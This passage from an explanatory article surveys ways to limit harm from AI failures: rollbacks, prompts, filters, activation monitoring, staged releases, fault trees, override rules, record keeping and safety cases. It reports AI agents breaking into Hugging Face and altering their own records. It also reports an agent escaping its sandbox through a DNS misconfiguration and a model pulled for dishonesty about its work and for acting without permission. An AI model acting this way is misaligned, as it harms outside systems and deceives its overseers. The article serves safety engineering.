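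The results also concern common failures. Closing 85 per cent of a gap is a large improvement, but a model that originally deceived people in 40 per cent of the test cases would still do so in 6 per cent. A benchmark of 300 questions with no failures would only show that the failure rate was below about 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs last through much more reinforcement learning, which a commercial model might well undergo. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each trial would take so long.

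A newly discovered failure may have no benchmark. As future work, Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that would turn a few transcripts of such a failure into a realistic evaluation, which should be hard for the model to recognise as a test.

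## What can be done when the cause is not found?

When a product is harming people, its developer has to act before anyone can explain the failure, and a failure in a learned component may never be fully explained. The developer can still limit the harm in several ways, but they differ in how much the developer can promise afterwards. Restoring old weights brings back behaviour that people have already observed, while adding a sentence to a prompt only makes some replies less likely.

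### Going back to an earlier model

An engineer can restore the old weights without knowing why the new ones failed. If the team also restores the old prompt, tools and settings, the model behaves as it did before the update. No other quick repair of a learned component gives such a firm guarantee, but restoring the old version also brings back its faults.

A rollback removes whatever the new version did better, and it takes time. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

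A rollback doesn't help when the fault is older than any version the team could still use, as with the goblins, which built up over several models. It also can't recall an email that an agent has already sent. Developers use models to write training data and to score other models' answers, so a fault can survive in a model that nobody thought to roll back. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI now recommends that developers be able to identify all such uses so they can remove the effects.

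### Adding an instruction to the prompt

A prompt change takes minutes, needs no training and is easy to reverse, which is why OpenAI tried one on GPT-4o before it began the rollback. But the change isn't guaranteed to work, because no code makes the model follow the new instruction. The fault also stays in the weights, so OpenAI's instruction against goblins suppressed the habit in Codex only while the instruction was in the prompt.

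The main drawback of adding an instruction is its side effects, such as the drop in coding quality after Anthropic limited the length of Claude's answers. A team that adds an instruction after every incident also ends up with dozens whose combined effect nobody has measured, and an instruction written for one model may affect the next one differently. Anthropic now runs model-specific evaluations on every prompt change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

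### Filtering inputs and outputs

A filter checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. A list of banned words guarantees that no reply containing a listed word will get through, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code. But a reply can be offensive without using any of those words.

To catch the rest, developers train a second model as a filter that recognises harmful replies. *Planning for Mistakes* points out that both models are much less likely to fail together if they are largely independent and trained for different tasks. Even so, the filter can raise many false alarms when harmful replies are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 replies is harmful, and the filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful replies and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million replies, it blocks 95 harmful ones, misses 5 and blocks nearly 10,000 harmless ones. About 99 per cent of the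 blocked replies are therefore harmless. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the filter more lenient, but it will then miss more harmful replies.

Filters can also check for unusual inputs. If a camera image is very dark or blurred, a driverless train can slow down instead of relying on its obstacle detector. The National Academies committee recommends such a filter for every learned component, but warns that its measured accuracy depends on the assumption that the unusual inputs used in testing resemble those that will turn up later, which nobody can check before deployment.

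Monitoring an AI agent is similar, but it often raises an alarm after an action instead of blocking it beforehand. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system that OpenAI expanded after the attack on Hugging Face. Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In November 2026, OpenAI said that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. By these figures, an agent could act for about an hour before anyone stopped it, which would still have cut short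 the attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July.

### Releasing to a few users first

A staged release limits how many people a new fault reaches while the developer watches for it. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, and the old model fails badly in 1 of 10,000 and the new one in 2 of 10,000. If 1 per cent of users get the new model, the developer should expect two failures a day among them instead of one. After one day, nobody could distinguish that difference from chance. After ten days, the expected numbers are 20 and 10, and the old model would have less than a 1 per cent chance of producing 20 or more failures. By then the new model will have caused about 10 extra failures, compared with about 1,000 if all users had received it.

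Releasing a change to a few users first delays it for everyone else, and works only if the developer counts the right failures. OpenAI's small test of the flattering GPT-4o measured whether users liked the answers, and they did. The first users may also differ from everyone else. OpenAI has since planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers, who may be more experienced or more forgiving than ordinary users. Companies often start with their own employees. At Anthropic, according to InfoQ (2026), this didn't reveal the problems with Claude Code because staff were using different versions from the public. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public version, and plans "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users.

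Limiting the number of users doesn't limit the damage from a single agent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release.

### Turning an incident into an evaluation

After a failure, a team can add the case to its evaluations and run it on every later version. Passing this test supports a weaker conclusion for a learned component than for written software. When the written mail filter passes a test with one supplier's invoice, an engineer can read the rule and see that it treats every listed supplier the same way. The learned filter has no such rule, so an engineer can't tell by reading it whether the result extends to other mail. Retraining it on the blocked invoice let that invoice through, but the filter also stopped blocking fraud.

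An evaluation for that incident therefore needs invoices from other new suppliers, with different wording and sending times, and frauds that the filter must still block. For a language model, each case needs repeated runs, because a single run can easily miss an occasional fault. Since these tests only sample the model's behaviour, even a perfect score only puts an upper limit, given by the rule of three, on how often the failure occurs on similar inputs. It proves nothing about other inputs.

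Evaluations also lose value as developers train models to pass them. Anthropic's automated researchers found this when they used a single benchmark. A team can preserve the value of some test cases by keeping them out of training. The National Academies committee recommends that a separate team collect all the test data. OpenAI wants developers to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, since a model that recognises a test might behave differently in real use.

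A good evaluation can justify a decision even when nobody can explain the model's behavior in terms of its weights. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and tended to go ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI could withhold the model without knowing which part of the training was responsible. It hoped to go back to the same base model and run reinforcement learning again.

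### Treating the model as an unreliable part

Safety engineers have long built reliable systems out of parts that fail. One of their tools, the fault tree, starts with an accident and works backwards through the events that could lead to it. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends that engineers enter a model's wrong prediction in the tree without breaking it down further, because they can rarely say exactly what caused it. They then change the design so that something else must also go wrong before anyone gets hurt.

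For example, a driverless train can trap a passenger in its doors only if the camera model misses the passenger and the door's pressure sensor also fails, or if an operator has switched off both protections. Suppose the model misses 1 person in 1,000 and the sensor fails 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, they happen together once in 10 million cases.

However, a model's mistakes usually depend on the circumstances. According to the textbook, a detector with an average accuracy of 99.99 per cent might still miss people in wheelchairs every time. Only the sensor would then protect them, and their risk would be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the average. Adding a different type of sensor might help, but a second copy of the same model would make the same mistakes.

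The National Academies committee also wants designers to balance the cost of a more accurate component against the cost of handling its errors elsewhere in the system. But it doesn't think protection around the model is enough, and concludes that developers must redesign learned components to keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions they will operate in. This seems right when no independent protection exists. For example, nothing as simple as the pressure sensor that detects a person in a doorway can detect a person 200 metres down the track.

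### A written rule that overrides a learned controller

*Planning for Mistakes* describes a train whose speed depends on a learned controller, with a separate safety controller that brakes if a gyro sensor shows the train leaning dangerously in a curve. Engineers call this arrangement a doer and a checker. The checker can be a very short program. Let *v* be the train's speed in metres per second and ω its rate of turn in radians per second, which the gyro measures. The sideways acceleration is

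*a* = *v* × ω

The rule is to ignore the learned controller and brake whenever the train's sideways acceleration, *a* = *v*ω, is above 1 metre per second squared. In a curve with a radius of 400 metres, the turning rate ω is the speed *v* divided by 400, so the train reaches the limit at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. If the train enters the curve at 25 metres per second, *a* is about 1.56 and the brakes come on. An engineer can establish by reading one line of code that, as long as the sensor and brakes work, this happens whatever the controller's weights or requests.

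The rule reacts only once the train is turning. If the train slows by 1 metre per second every second, it needs five seconds and about 112 metres to get back to the limit. The engineers must therefore either set the limit low enough that the train can briefly exceed it safely, or write another rule that uses a track map to brake before the curve.

The rule also can't protect a person standing on a straight stretch of track, because ω is zero there and so *a* is zero at any speed. A rule to brake when someone is on the track would need a learned component to recognise people in camera images. The rule doesn't make the train useful either, since a controller that never left the station would obey it. Finally, an override needs a safe action to fall back on. Braking is usually safe for a train, but a medical chatbot may cause harm by refusing to answer an urgent question.

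Rules that confine an agent can also have gaps. OpenAI had isolated its research models from the internet, but its rules blocked only the routes that somebody had thought of. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got limited internet access through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI says it then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

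### Records to keep before anything fails

Most tests of a suspected cause require the team to recreate the system as it was when it failed. If nobody saved the old prompt or data, the team cannot run those tests.

| Record | Question it can answer later |
|---|---|
| Weights of every released version, with some checkpoints from training | Did the behaviour arrive with this version, and is there an earlier one to restore? |
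| Training data, labels and reward signals for each stage | What might have taught the behaviour, and does it disappear after retraining without it? |
| Every version of the system prompt, with dates | Does the failure disappear without a particular line? |
| Tools, permissions and the code around the model | What could the agent do, and did ordinary software cause the failure? |
| Randomness settings, hardware and server software | Does a replay match the original conditions? |
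| A random sample of inputs and outputs | How common was the failure before anyone complained, and have users' requests changed? |
| Later uses of the model's outputs | Which other models may have picked up the fault? |

The random sample has to be large. A service that keeps 1 in 1,000 of its million daily conversations will record a 1-in-10,000 failure about once every ten days. The team should also keep conversations that users complained about or a filter flagged. These provide examples to study, but the team can estimate how common the failure is only from the random sample.

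Storage costs money, and keeping conversations puts users' privacy at risk. Agents may also alter their own records, as some did during the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storage that allows each transcript to be written only once. Outside investigators will benefit from these records only if they get access to them.

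### Choosing a model that people can read

Some developers could avoid the problem by not using an opaque model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues for this in areas such as criminal justice. Many companies use a simple model to explain the decisions of a complicated one. Rudin objects that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, since an explanation that always matched the complicated model could replace it.

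She also disputes that opaque models are more accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. An algorithm that searches for short lists of rules found one with similar accuracy on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
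- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

The rule predicts no arrest for everyone else. If a clerk has entered four earlier offences instead of one, the defendant can see that the mistake changed the result. COMPAS is secret and complicated, so a defendant it scored might never find out. A readable rule can still be unfair, and this one treats young men differently from young women, but people can see that and argue about it.

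The usual reply is that nobody can write or read such rules for perception or open-ended language. The National Academies committee asks how anyone would specify that an image contains a car. A single pixel, unlike a person's age, means nothing by itself. Rudin's group has built image models that justify a label by displaying similar parts of training images, but training still determines what counts as similar.

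On tables of named features, readable models seem to lose little accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven versions of a readable method, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, with seven common machine learning methods on 20 data sets. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But opaque models have improved too. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that a neural network pretrained on artificial tables did better than earlier methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. A bank or court can train both kinds of model on its own data and compare them, and it should do so before accepting an opaque one for decisions it will have to explain.

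Even a readable model can lack a specification, however, as the learned mail filter did.

### Making the argument before a failure

In a safety case, the developer argues in advance, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed.

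On 28 September 2026, eight days after the DNS incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its guidelines include checking that training tasks don't reward cheating, attacking the company's own sandboxes to find gaps, and automatically pausing a run if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each be able to veto a run.

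Suppose a developer wants to show that the agents in a training run won't damage outside systems. It could argue that the agents have no route to the internet, that monitoring would stop any agent that found one, and that the model wouldn't try to get out. Engineers can check the network settings much as they check other written software, and they can measure how often the monitoring catches staged escapes. But they can support the claim about the model only with samples of its behaviour. The argument is therefore strongest where it depends least on the weights. OpenAI seems to agree. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during training the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring than on the model's good behaviour.

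Feakins and colleagues criticise many existing AI safety cases for relying on tests of a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. OpenAI's proposal partly met this criticism by starting during training, although it covered only reinforcement learning and left out deployment. By November, OpenAI reported that it was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It acknowledged that this slowed its releases.

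Another danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision the company has already made. Giving several people a veto helps, but the three OpenAI named all work for the company that wants to train the model. The blogger thezvi would also give a veto to the board and members of the technical staff. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to escape as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He considers the proposal far better than current practice, but doubts that it would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

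A safety case can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong. It records what the developer believed and why, so after an incident investigators can look for the claim that failed. If an agent escaped through DNS, for instance, they could check whether the developer had left DNS off its list of escape routes or had listed it but tested it badly.
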